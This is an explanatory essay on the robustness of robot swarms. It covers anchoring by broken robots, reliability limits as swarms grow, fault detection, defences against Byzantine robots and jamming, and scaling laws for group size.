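Bjerknes and Winfield used ten e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled laboratory robots, to find out how hard it is to pull free. They presented the work in 2010 and published it in 2013. The robots use infrared light instead of radio to stay together. Each one flashes 80 times a second, which lets the others distinguish it from background light. When a robot has gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, it estimates where the centre of the swarm is from which of its sensors detect flashing, and turns towards it.

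Robots lit by the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than shaded ones do, so the lit robots at the front move slowly forward. After 2.5 seconds with no other robot to avoid, they turn back towards the group, but by then the shaded robots have moved up behind them. The swarm moves towards the beacon at about 12 cm a minute.

Bjerknes and Winfield made one or two robots fail as the swarm travelled and timed how long the last working robot took to get clear of them. They call this the self-repair time, though the swarm leaves the broken robots behind rather than repairing them. The baseline is the time the swarm would take to pass a failed robot if that robot didn't slow it down. They ran each case ten times.

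| Failure | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot, completely | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots, completely | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s | Not given; only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

A dead robot may not slow the swarm at all. The difference from the baseline is 59 seconds, which is less than its standard error of about 69 seconds with ten runs of each kind. The difference between swarms with a dead robot and swarms with a robot that has only lost its motors is 492 seconds, about three and a half times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

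The last figure in the table, a mean of 1,279 seconds, probably understates the harm. The swarm never reached the beacon in four of the ten runs with two broken motors, so the mean presumably covers only the six runs that succeeded. Even then, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones, because a robot close to an anchor keeps circling it. In one filmed trial, two healthy robots got stuck this way and six of the ten robots arrived. A fifth of the swarm had failed, and performance fell by two fifths if the score is the number of robots that reach the beacon. Milner's measure of robustness would then be −0.2 for that trial, and −0.8 for a run in which no robots arrived.

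Bjerknes and Winfield also considered robots with failed infrared sensors. These slowed the swarm, but all of it reached the beacon.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield built a mathematical model to test whether a swarm with more robots can tolerate losing more of them, and found that beyond a certain size, extra robots make their swarm less reliable.

The model starts with a single robot. If robots fail at random at a constant rate, the chance that one still works after time t is

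s = e^(−t/M)

where M is the mean time before failure. They set M to eight hours, a figure that Carlson and Murphy obtained by tracking 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. (Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that e-pucks do worse, because of the design of their battery connector.)

Next, suppose the swarm works as long as at least k of its N robots do. Engineers call this a k-out-of-N system. The probability that it works is the sum of the probabilities that exactly k robots work, exactly k + 1, and so on up to all N:

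P = Σ (from i = k to N) C(N, i) · s^i · (1 − s)^(N−i)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i working robots from N. The first version of the model has N = 10 and k = 5, because the swarm needs at least five working robots to move towards the beacon. With these values, the swarm has a 99.5% chance of still working after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 minutes and 62% after about five and a half hours.

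This version assumes that broken robots are gone, but the experiment had shown that this is wrong, so Bjerknes and Winfield made two changes.

The first assumption is that a swarm of any size can cope as long as no more than a tenth of its robots have failed, which makes k = 0.9N. This is based on results with ten robots, where the swarm always got free with one motor failure but often didn't with two.

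The second concerns time. While the swarm is struggling to leave one broken robot, others may fail. Their earlier measurements showed that the swarm's speed v falls with the square root of its size, so v = C/√N, where C is a constant. Its diameter d grows with the square root of its size, so d = D√N, where D is another constant. The broken robot can be anywhere in the swarm, so on average the swarm has to move half its diameter to leave it behind. The self-repair time is then

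t = d/(2v) = (D/2C) · N

This is proportional to N. Ten robots needed 879 seconds with one motor failure, so the model uses 87.9N seconds.

Putting this time into the k-out-of-N formula gives the probability that no more than a tenth of the robots fail within one self-repair period:

| Robots | Self-repair time | Reliability if M is 8 hours | Reliability if M is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.97 | 1.00 |
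| 20 | 29 min | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 59 min | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 70 | 103 min | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 147 min | Below 0.01 | 0.63 |

With a mean time before failure of eight hours (28,800 seconds), the share of robots expected to fail during one self-repair period is 1 − e^(−87.9N/28,800), where N is the number of robots. This share reaches 10%, where failures start to become a problem, at about 35 robots, or at about 104 if the mean time before failure is 24 hours. The number of failures the swarm can tolerate grows in proportion to its size, but the number it should expect grows faster, because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and takes longer to escape from each failure.

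More reliable robots help a great deal. If their mean time before failure triples, the size at which the swarm is about 90% reliable rises from 20 robots to 70. But such robots cost more, and part of the appeal of swarms is that their robots are cheap and expendable.

### How much rests on ten robots

A limit of forty robots is surprisingly low, and the exact number is uncertain. Bjerknes and Winfield tested one algorithm on ten robots, and they say the 10% threshold may not hold for larger swarms.

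The self-repair time is probably the weakest step. The geometry describes a swarm moving past a robot that does nothing, which took ten robots 328 seconds. The other 551 seconds came from anchoring, and nothing in the geometry implies that this part grows with the swarm. If it stayed at 551 seconds, a swarm of 40 would have a reliability of 0.90 instead of 0.51, and the expected share of failures would reach 10% at 76 robots instead of 35. Anchoring could also grow faster than in the model, which would lower the limit. A limit would exist in all these cases because a larger swarm always takes longer to move past a broken robot.

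The model also assumes that every failure is a motor failure that leaves the robot's signals on. If only one failure in three were of this kind and the others did no harm, the 24-hour column would apply. On the other hand, each figure in the table covers a single self-repair period, which is less than an hour for 40 robots, and a swarm that has to work all day must get through many of these periods.

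Bjerknes and Winfield argue that swarms are not automatically robust. The exact limit matters little to this argument, because a single counterexample is enough to support it. That counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is, though. The experiment also doesn't show that a centrally controlled team would have done better, because it didn't include one. A coordinator that had identified the stopped robot could order the others to leave it, provided the coordinator itself was still working.

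*Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) gives a second example of anchoring, with a different algorithm. The simulated swarms had 25 to 60 robots modelled on young locusts. Each robot approaches neighbours that are too far away and avoids those that are too close, which leads the whole group to move in one direction. The algorithm uses no beacon and does not treat lit robots differently. When some robots got stuck, the healthy ones clustered around them and took longer to align, if they aligned at all. The same percentage of stuck robots seemed to disrupt larger swarms more. Anchoring is therefore likely to be a risk wherever robots steer by their neighbours' positions.

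The result should not hold where robots don't steer by each other. If one robot that collects items alone breaks down, the group loses only that robot's share of the work and perhaps some floor space. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 real robots that collect training data for a shared learning system. One robot lost the link to a motion sensor in its base, restarted where it stood and was back at work 13 minutes later, while the others carried on. They could carry on because each robot works independently, not because the group lacks a centre. These robots are connected to the cloud and are not a swarm.

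Even when robots work independently, faulty ones can block the others if space is tight. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated five robots digging a tunnel 80 cm wide. Robots with worn digging tools stood at the soil face and kept the others from reaching it, so spare robots would have had to queue behind them too.

How robust a swarm appears also depends on the type of failure tested. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies relying on a swarm's built-in tolerance usually show it finishing its mission with fewer robots, or with replacements. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, for instance, "partial robot failures" seems to mean that part of the swarm drops out. A robot that partly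 fails but still influences its neighbours is a much harder test.

### Robots that notice a broken neighbour

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, with robots that detect a faulty neighbour and stop it from influencing them. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, agreed that adding more robots can't solve partial failures. His robots compared their neighbours' behaviour with internal models of how a healthy robot behaves.

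The simplest way to detect a failure is to have every robot send a regular signal and look for any that stop. In one system modelled on fireflies, the robots flashed in unison, and a robot that stopped flashing counted as broken. This works for complete failures, which are the harmless ones, but Shefi and colleagues point out that a robot that can't move but keeps signalling may escape detection.

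O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, got round this by having two robots describe the same behaviour. Each robot keeps a list of six yes-or-no facts about itself, such as whether it has a neighbour nearby and whether it is driving at more than 80% of its top speed. A neighbour makes the same list by observing the robot. If a robot's motors have failed, its own list shows it is driving, because it sent the command, but the neighbour's list shows it is not. When the lists disagree in 88% of 29 consecutive comparisons, the neighbour declares a fault.

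The neighbour then drives up to the faulty robot and puts it through a series of tests, such as responding to a message, turning on each wheel and driving in a straight line. The first test that the robot fails identifies the fault, and the neighbour applies the matching remedy (a restart, new sensors or new motors). If the remedy works, the neighbour stores the pattern of disagreement with the diagnosis and shares both with the swarm, so the next robot with a similar pattern can skip the tests.

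In simulations by O'Keeffe and colleagues, swarms of 10 to 160 robots identified 68% to 76% of faults from memory, and 3% to 5% of their attempts to do so failed. A swarm that started with an earlier swarm's memory identified 93% of faults from memory. However, O'Keeffe and colleagues only assumed the repairs, and they knew of no swarm robot that could replace another's motors.

They also reran the beacon task in simulation, with ten robots of which one to five were faulty. Without diagnosis, every type of fault made the swarm do worse than a healthy one, except partial loss of sensing in some cases. Robots that couldn't see behind them didn't turn back towards the group, so they kept going and the others followed. With diagnosis, the faulty swarm did much better and sometimes beat the healthy one.

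Repair accounts for only part of the improvement in that last result. While one robot tests another, the pair repels the rest of the swarm, which then travels faster because it is a smaller group. A fairer test would compare diagnosis with a rule that only makes robots keep away from a robot they suspect is faulty.

Shefi and colleagues tried roughly that rule. Their robots sense only with cameras, and a moving camera makes a stationary neighbour look as if it is moving. So each robot pauses at intervals, as locusts do, to watch its neighbours. It treats any neighbour that stays still for the whole pause as faulty and ignores it unless the two get too close.

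Two healthy robots that pause at the same moment each flag the other as broken. When robots avoided every robot they had flagged, the swarm split into groups heading in different directions. The best remedy was to treat each flagged robot as broken only half the time, at random. With 8 of 40 robots stuck, a swarm that followed this rule became almost as well aligned as one with perfect information about which robots were broken. Without pauses, the swarm failed to move as a group at all. These results measure only the alignment of the healthy robots, and frequent stopping presumably slows the swarm somewhat.

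Intermittent faults are harder to detect than lasting ones. A robot that loses its position signal for a few seconds may seem to be working normally by the time anyone checks it, and the wrong information may already have spread. Oğuz and colleagues address this problem in formations of 20 robots that organise themselves into a hierarchy under a leader. Each robot sets up a backup path to the leader in advance and compares the position information that arrives by the two paths. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the robot switches to the backup until the fault clears. The formations kept their shape, with few false alarms.

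Oğuz and colleagues chose this hybrid control because, they say, intermittent faults are much easier to detect in centralised systems and fixed networks than in a swarm whose connections change all the time. Their method assumes that the leader has no faults. The swarm would have to replace a faulty leader, which their type of hierarchy allows but these experiments did not test.

A robot can also handle some of its failures without help. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) compares several ways of sharing out rescue work when half of all attempts to move, inspect or rescue fail. Robots using an algorithm to agree on who does what made 9,763 rescues. Adding a behaviour tree, a control program that checks the result of each step before choosing the next, raised the total to 28,364. Most of the robustness came from how each robot carried out its task rather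 than how the group coordinated. A centrally controlled robot could run the same behaviour tree.

Tests on real robots are still rare. *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* describes a test with seven robots, three standard swarm tasks and several kinds of sensor and motor fault. The robots learned what normal behaviour looked like during the task and reliably detected faults in one another. The swarm was smaller than the ten robots Bjerknes and Winfield used, and far smaller than the swarms for which their model predicts serious problems. There seems to be no published test on real robots of whether fault detection removes the limit at 40 robots.

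### Withdrawing robots before they break

All these methods respond only after a fault occurs. In most of the experiments, a robot works perfectly until the researchers switch something off. But real robots often wear out gradually as dust collects in their motors and on their sensors, so there may be time to act before they fail.

In O'Keeffe and Millard's simulation of tunnelling robots, each robot monitors its own power use to detect motor wear early. A motor with dust in it draws more power to keep up its speed, and power use roughly doubles before the robot slows down noticeably. If the median of its last 50 readings is above a threshold, the robot returns to the tunnel entrance for maintenance while it can still drive. Without this rule, every robot with worn motors eventually ran out of power in the tunnel. With it, the swarm dug more and no robot broke down in the cases O'Keeffe and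 Millard tested.

A fixed threshold for detecting faults has to be worked out in advance to suit the robot and the job. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, replaced it with a comparison between robots. Each robot records short stretches of its own speed, turning and power use. A record's score rises when the robot keeps behaving that way and falls when its neighbours behave that way too. Persistent, unusual behaviour eventually pushes the score past a threshold, and the robot counts as faulty. O'Keeffe borrowed the idea from a model of antibodies, which multiply when they recognise an infection but have to leave the body's own cells alone.

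In his simulations, a part in perfect condition has a health of 1. The best time to withdraw a robot is when health has fallen to about 0.75, because earlier withdrawal wastes working time and later withdrawal means slower work. At 0.3 or below, some robots with worn motors could no longer get back. The basic version of the method typically detected motor wear when health was between 0.40 and 0.53, and a version that remembered earlier faults typically detected it between 0.54 and 0.60. Both versions detected wear later than ideal, but usually early enough for the robot to get back.

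Foraging swarms that used the method achieved on average 70% to 97% of what they would have achieved with robots that never wore out. In most of the cases O'Keeffe tested, no robot broke down away from the base. He tested swarms of up to 20 robots and ran each experiment ten times.

Foraging is mostly parallel work, in which a broken robot does limited harm, so these results don't show how much early withdrawal would help the beacon swarm, though it ought to help even more there. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, a robot that leaves under its own power never becomes an anchor, so preventing failures this way has the same effect as increasing the mean time before failure. If two out of three failing robots left in time, that mean time would effectively rise from eight hours to 24, and the limit would rise from about 35 robots to about 104. The swarm would need somewhere to maintain robots,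 though, and enough spares to cover for those that are away.

The method also depends on the size and condition of the swarm. With fewer than about five robots, there was too little normal behaviour to compare with, and false alarms were more common. False alarms also increased, especially in the versions with memory, when six or more robots out of ten were wearing out at once. This is likely to happen when robots start work on the same day in the same dusty conditions.

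## What if some robots are hostile, or all share the same flaw?

Bjerknes and Winfield's reliability model assumes that robots fail at random and independently. Spare robots give much less protection if an attacker picks the robots whose loss does the most harm, or if a bug in software that every robot runs makes them all fail together.

Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it may do anything, including send false information. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, use the word for any robot that doesn't behave as intended, whether because of a programming error, a broken part or an attack. Other robots often can't tell these causes apart. As Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a robot with a dirty sensor looks just like one that sends the same wrong reading on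 purpose. Hostile robots are more dangerous, though, because they can act together and time their false reports to coincide with other robots' mistakes.

### How one robot can steer the rest

Swarms often have to agree on a number, such as a heading or a temperature. In a common method, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. If every robot follows the rule and the network stays connected, the values converge. But a single robot can bring the whole group to any value by setting its own to that value and never changing it, as LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013).

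Suppose four robots, all within range of each other, have to agree on a heading. Three honest ones start at 10°, 20° and 30°, and the fourth always reports 100°. After one round of averaging, the honest robots are all at 40°. After two rounds they are at 55°, and after ten they are above 95°. Each round closes a quarter of their remaining average gap to 100°, because one of the four headings they average is always 100°.

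### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc and colleagues' defence is a filter called W-MSR (short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The designer first chooses F, the number of liars to tolerate. In each round, every honest robot then takes three steps:

1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
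3. It averages its own value with whatever is left.

With F = 1, the first round for the same four robots goes like this:

| Robot's own value | Values received | Discarded | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 20°, 30°, 100° | 100° | 20° |
| 20° | 10°, 30°, 100° | 10°, 100° | 25° |
| 30° | 10°, 20°, 100° | 10°, 100° | 25° |

The honest robots also discard the 100° in every later round, and settle at 25°. The filter works because a lie outside the range of the honest values is always among the F most extreme, so every honest robot discards it. A lie inside that range may get through, but it can't move an honest robot's value out of the range.

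The liar still has some influence. The honest average was 20°, and a liar that always reported 0° would have brought the group to 15° instead of 25°. LeBlanc and colleagues note that in a simulated network of 14 robots, one liar could choose any result within the honest robots' starting range. This matters more when the honest robots' starting values differ widely.

### The network the filter needs

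Staying within the range doesn't guarantee agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot has links to everyone in its own group and to two robots in the other. One group starts at one value and the other at a different value, and F is 2. Every robot receives two values that differ from its own and discards both, so no robot ever changes its value. The groups never agree, even though no robot is lying and an attacker would have to remove five robots to split the network.

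The network therefore needs a stronger property, which LeBlanc and colleagues call r-robustness. For any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group must contain a robot with r or more neighbours outside that group. If each honest robot has at most F liars among its neighbours, a network with r = 2F + 1 guarantees agreement. At least F + 1 of the 2F + 1 outside neighbours are honest, and the filter can discard only F of their values, so at least one honest outside value remains.

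If the whole network has at most F liars and each sends everyone the same value, the exact condition is weaker. For any two groups, either every robot in one group must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least F + 1 robots across the two groups must each have that many neighbours outside their own group. The four robots above meet this condition for one liar. If the groups have two robots each, every robot has two outside neighbours. In every other case, one group is a single robot, which has three.

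### What the protection costs

Lee and Panagou (2024), in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*, proved that an r-robust network needs at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links, however many robots it has. The highest robustness that n robots can reach is n/2, rounded up. With r = 2F + 1, the minimum requirements are:

| Liars per neighbourhood (F) | Neighbours per robot | Robots | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
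| 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 30 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 | 165 |
| 10 | 21 | 41 | 630 |

Tolerating even one liar per neighbourhood can be hard for a sparse swarm because its robots have few links. A hundred robots in Milner's warehouse, with a range of one metre, would have about three neighbours each on average, so many would have fewer than three. Movement helps, since the network only has to be robust at regular intervals. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network that was guaranteed to be robust in only one round out of ten, and the robots still agreed, but more slowly. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) reduces the number of links needed by letting robots relay values over several hops.

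Designers also have trouble knowing whether they have met the condition. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) points out that checking it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large networks. The paper also notes that agreement can fail completely if the estimate of F is wrong.

The filter can also discard true reports. If only one robot has seen a fire, its neighbours reject its report as an extreme value. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, point out that F + 1 honest robots must observe a change independently before the swarm responds. In their alternative, one observer is enough. Robots accuse neighbours they catch misbehaving, and the accusations spread through the swarm. An accusation shows only that at least one of the two robots is bad, since the accuser may be lying. So each robot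 finds the largest set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and ignores the observations of both robots in each of those accusations.

This method needs no estimate of F, and the network only has to stay connected after losing any F robots. However, it assumes that honest robots never accuse each other by mistake, and it ignores observations from some honest robots as well as hostile ones. In an example with seven robots, the swarm ignored the observations of the two hostile robots and two honest ones, though the honest two could still do their share of the work.

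### Making lies expensive

Strobel and colleagues tested a different defence on up to 24 small wheeled robots. The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what share of it was white (the true share was 25%). They also ran a blockchain, a shared record of which every robot keeps a copy and which no single robot can secretly change. Submitting an estimate cost 40 tokens. A program on the blockchain averaged the estimates, refunded the robots whose estimates were close to the swarm's current average, and gave them the other robots' payments. Robots that kept submitting false estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer submit anything.

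Nine of the 24 robots (37.5%) always reported 0% white, so a plain average of the reports would have been about 16%. With the tokens, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, but the swarm took longer to reach a result. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them hostile, the median error stayed below 3 percentage points.

Nine may have been close to the limit for this attack. The program computes its first average without rejecting anyone, so nine liars pull that average 9.4 points below the truth. According to Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, the program rejects estimates more than ten points from the average. A tenth liar would have put accurate estimates just outside that limit. (Strobel and colleagues print the limit as 20 points, but then the program would have accepted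 reports of 0% as well, so ten is probably right.)

Zakir and colleagues found that the method fails when half the swarm is hostile from the start. Their false estimates pull the average down, and the program then rejects accurate estimates from honest robots that join later. Every robot can also read a fixed limit, so hostile robots can avoid punishment by keeping their lies small enough to stay within it.

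### Letting strangers in

Those experiments were designed to let robots join partway through, which helps when there is more work but also lets attackers in. In the system Zakir and colleagues propose, robots vote on which others to remove, each using its own judgement, and newcomers must submit a number of valid estimates before they can vote.

The hardest test began with twelve honest robots. Every newcomer was hostile, and two more arrived for each robot the swarm removed. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they voted out honest robots and took over. When they needed ten valid estimates, the hostile share still rose as high as 80%, but it fell below 33% in the last 15 minutes, when the researchers had stopped adding hostile robots. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the swarm could survive an endless supply. Most of the evidence is from simulation, and the researchers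 ran each setting only once on eight real robots.

Pacheco and colleagues aimed for a firmer guarantee. Their twelve real robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark, and decided only once robots holding more than two thirds of the staked tokens had reported. A higher threshold could let attackers holding under a third of the tokens block every decision by staying silent, while a lower one could let them form a majority of those who had reported.

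In 160 trials with real robots and one to four attackers, the robots never agreed on a wrong answer, though three or four attackers delayed them a lot. In 400 longer simulated runs, all with four attackers, the robots agreed on a wrong answer five times, because an honest robot's mistake added to the attackers' false reports. These results are compatible because only 40 of the real trials had four attackers, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 80. Some attackers also stood in front of the landmark, which no voting rule can prevent.

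All these defences need at least a majority of the robots to be honest. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by having each robot judge its neighbours' radio signals instead of their messages. If one robot poses as several, its signals give clues that they come from the same transmitter. Each clue is weak, so a robot ignores a neighbour until a statistical test makes it confident that the neighbour is genuine. The test stays valid however often the robot repeats it.

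In 35 trials, five honest robots never trusted any of the nine hostile identities they faced. They needed about 40 signal samples per link to classify every neighbour correctly. Robots using an earlier method needed only 24, but they trusted neighbours until they had evidence against them. They accepted about 70 hostile messages per trial, and the group's final heading was outside the honest range every time.

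The nine identities belonged to three robots, so 37.5% of the robots were hostile, the same share as in Strobel's experiment. The method should also work when most of the robots are hostile, provided each robot has a detector that does better than chance. Signals that expose a false identity presumably wouldn't expose a hacked robot that sends false information under its own identity, so catching one would require another kind of detector.

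### A guarded coordinator

A coordinator can do the same job with far fewer links. If the four robots in the heading example sent their values to a central computer, it could take the median, 25°, which the filter took several rounds to reach. With 41 robots, the computer would need 41 links instead of 630, and the median would stay within the range of the honest robots' values with up to 20 robots anywhere in the group sending false ones. Because the computer receives every report, it can also check each robot against all the others and cut off one that lies. Wardega and colleagues acknowledge that central coordination helps detect faults, and that the structured sites where industry uses it allow strict physical security.

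None of this helps if an attacker captures the coordinator, because the attacker can then send any robot anywhere. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of capturing each machine, independently of the rest. A swarm of twelve that can withstand four hostile robots is in danger only if at least five are captured, and the probability of that is 0.4%. To be equally safe, the coordinator would need a chance of capture about 23 times lower than a robot's. That seems achievable for a computer in a locked room, but probably not for one on a drone.

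The swarm defences also have central elements. Wardega and colleagues rely on a central authority to give each robot its identity before the mission, and Strobel's swarm starts with a fixed list of members. A blockchain gives every robot a record of the whole group's reports, so a group that uses one isn't a swarm in the strict sense.

### Jamming

Jamming drowns out messages with noise, and short links resist it better than long ones. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. The signal from a neighbour 10 cm away is therefore 10,000 times as strong as the signal from an equally powerful jammer 10 m away. If the robot relies on a coordinator 50 m away, the jammer's signal is 25 times as strong as the coordinator's. A jammer close to the coordinator can also block reports from every robot at once. Cables or a second radio channel would help, as would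 robots that can stop safely or steer themselves when they lose contact.

A powerful enough jammer, or several spread around the site, would block even the local links throughout a swarm. The robots in Milner's warehouse would then reach the delivery area only by chance.

Jamming also makes a swarm less able to tolerate robots that send false information. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that if each robot loses up to k incoming links, the network's robustness can fall by up to k. To guarantee that the network tolerates one such robot per neighbourhood after each robot has lost two incoming links, designers need a 5-robust network, which has at least 30 links instead of nine.

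### When every robot has the same bug

In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes many parts fail in the same way. Robots in a swarm are often identical and run the same software, so a programming error in one is in all of them. Having no leader doesn't help, because the error is already in every robot and doesn't have to spread. A centrally controlled team has the same problem, plus any bugs in the coordinator.

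Most defences against robots that send false data work by detecting disagreement, which makes a shared flaw worse in one respect. If a software error adds 10° to every robot's compass reading, all the robots agree and the filter detects no error. If one robot has a correct compass, the filter discards its reading as extreme, and a token system would fine the robot for reporting it. Strobel and colleagues say their protection fails when more than half the robots are Byzantine, and a shared bug can make all of them Byzantine at once.

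All the robots can also share a security hole. Kaminsky and colleagues mention that testers gained full control of several commercial robots made by Unitree. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a hole that gives control of every robot in the swarm of twelve. The swarm's total risk then rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Quadrupling the swarm to 48 robots, so that it can withstand 16 hostile ones, reduces the risk from separate break-ins to almost nothing, but the total risk is still 1%.

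Adding more robots of the same kind can't reduce that 1%, but using different kinds might. Pacheco and colleagues want to combine robots from several owners, so that one designer's or programmer's mistake doesn't affect them all. They admit that the owners' interests may conflict, which could give some of them reasons to cheat. The robots would also need to share some software, since they must all follow the same voting rules. Zakir and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between a vote to change such rules and the change taking effect, so that the swarm or a human supervisor has time to reject a bad change.

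## Does adding robots keep helping?

Adding robots usually helps only up to a point. In a fixed space, a swarm's output typically rises as robots join, peaks and then falls. The best number of robots depends on the job, the floor space and how the robots move. A centrally controlled team has a best size too. Some jobs also have a limit unrelated to crowding. For example, a large formation gradually loses its shape if its members steer only by their neighbours.

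### Why output rises, peaks and falls

In *Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms*, Hamann, Aust and Reina (2020) sort swarms into three classes, according to whether performance keeps rising in proportion to group size, levels off, or rises and then declines. They consider the last pattern typical of swarms, because robots take up space and eventually get in each other's way. If a published performance curve never stops rising, they suspect the researchers tested too few robots or made the task bigger along with the group.

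The most obvious cause of the decline is shared space. *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (Liu, Werfel and colleagues, 2025) studied robots that drive to random goals and stop whenever another robot is just ahead. Robots that always head straight for their goals end up in permanent jams. Random turns break up the jams but make every trip longer, and a larger group needs more of them. By the paper's formula, 16 robots in one simulated arena need enough randomness to make their trips 1.4 times as long as a straight line, and 64 robots need enough to make them 2.9 times as long, though the formula somewhat overestimates the randomness needed. In trials with real robots, too, the rate at which the group reached its goals rose and then fell as density increased.

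Identical robots are especially prone to jams in narrow corridors. If two meet head-on and follow the same rule, each can keep making the move that blocks the other, as *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) points out.

Queues are another cause, since in many jobs all the robots have to go to the same place. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) counts contacts between robots in a closed arena. When the robots gathered at the brightest point of a light, going from 50 to 100 robots multiplied the contacts by 87, although the number of possible pairs only quadrupled. When 100 robots with the same controller circled the light, they had about a hundredth as many contacts.

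Coordination also takes time. Robots may have to exchange messages or wait for the others to agree before working on the task.

### Four scaling laws

*Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (Hamann and Reina, 2021) compares three laws from parallel computing that roboticists use to describe these curves. Each gives the speedup S, the output of N robots divided by the output of one.

Amdahl's law is

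S = N / (1 + σ(N − 1))

where σ is the share of the work that robots can't do side by side (the e in the Karp–Flatt metric). Suppose a delivery takes a lone robot 50 seconds, including one second at a drop-off point that only one robot can use at a time. Then σ is 0.02. The drop-off point can't handle more than one delivery a second, which is the output of 50 lone robots, so S can never exceed 50 (1/σ).

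Gustafson's law is more optimistic:

S = N − σ(N − 1)

It assumes that the job grows with the group, so the shared part never becomes a bottleneck. In the warehouse, this would mean adding drop-off points as robots join.

Neither law allows output to fall. Gunther's Universal Scalability Law does, because it adds a term to Amdahl's:

S = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ is contention, the time robots lose queuing for something they share. The new constant, κ, represents the time they spend keeping their information consistent. For each job the group completes, each of the N robots spends a little time doing this with each of the N − 1 others.

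With σ = 0.02 and κ = 0.0005, the three laws give these speedups:

| Robots | Gustafson | Amdahl | Universal Scalability Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 12.7 |
| 44 | 43.1 | 23.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 33.6 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 196.0 | 40.2 | 8.0 |

In the last column, 100 robots do slightly less work than 20 robots, and 200 do slightly less than 10. At 100 robots, the group spends 7.9 times as much robot time on each job as a lone robot would. Queuing accounts for 2.0 of the 7.9 and coordination for 5.0.

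To find the peak, turn the formula upside down:

1/S = (1 − σ)/N + (σ − κ) + κN

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the last one grows. Their sum is smallest when the two changes cancel out, which happens when (1 − σ)/N² = κ. The peak is therefore at

N = √((1 − σ)/κ)

In the example this is √(0.98/0.0005), or about 44 robots. Contention hardly changes where the peak is, but it greatly reduces the speedup there. Without queuing, the speedup would peak at 22.6 with 45 robots.

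The group size with the highest performance is rarely the best one to buy. Hamann and colleagues recommend subtracting the robots' cost from their performance. Going from 30 robots to 44 raises the speedup only from 14.9 to 15.7. If each robot costs a tenth of what a lone robot produces, the best group size is about 32.

Hamann proposed a fourth law specifically for swarms:

P = aN^b e^(cN)

The constant a sets the scale. The exponent b describes how well robots work together, and c, which is negative, describes interference: each additional robot multiplies the whole group's performance by e^c. The logarithm of P is ln a + b ln N + cN. Its slope, b/N + c, is zero at N = −b/c, where performance peaks. With b = 1 and c = −1/44, the peak is again at 44 robots, but at 200 robots the swarm keeps only 13% of its peak performance, compared with 51% under the Universal Scalability Law. Two laws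 can therefore predict the same peak but very different performance for larger groups, so researchers need to test the full range of sizes.

Fitting the Universal Scalability Law to Milner and colleagues' results for all nine group sizes gives a peak of 72 deliveries at about 124 robots. The fitted curve gives 40 deliveries at 30 robots, where they recorded 33, which supports the suspicion that chance lowered that score. The fit doesn't prove that output declines after the peak, because the recorded fall from 74 deliveries with 100 robots to 69 with 150 is also small enough to be chance. Output may level off instead.

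### Robots that block each other

The κ term is slightly puzzling in a swarm. Gunther had computers in mind, where every machine may have to exchange data with every other. Robots that communicate only with their neighbours avoid this, so it is unclear why their output should fall as more are added.

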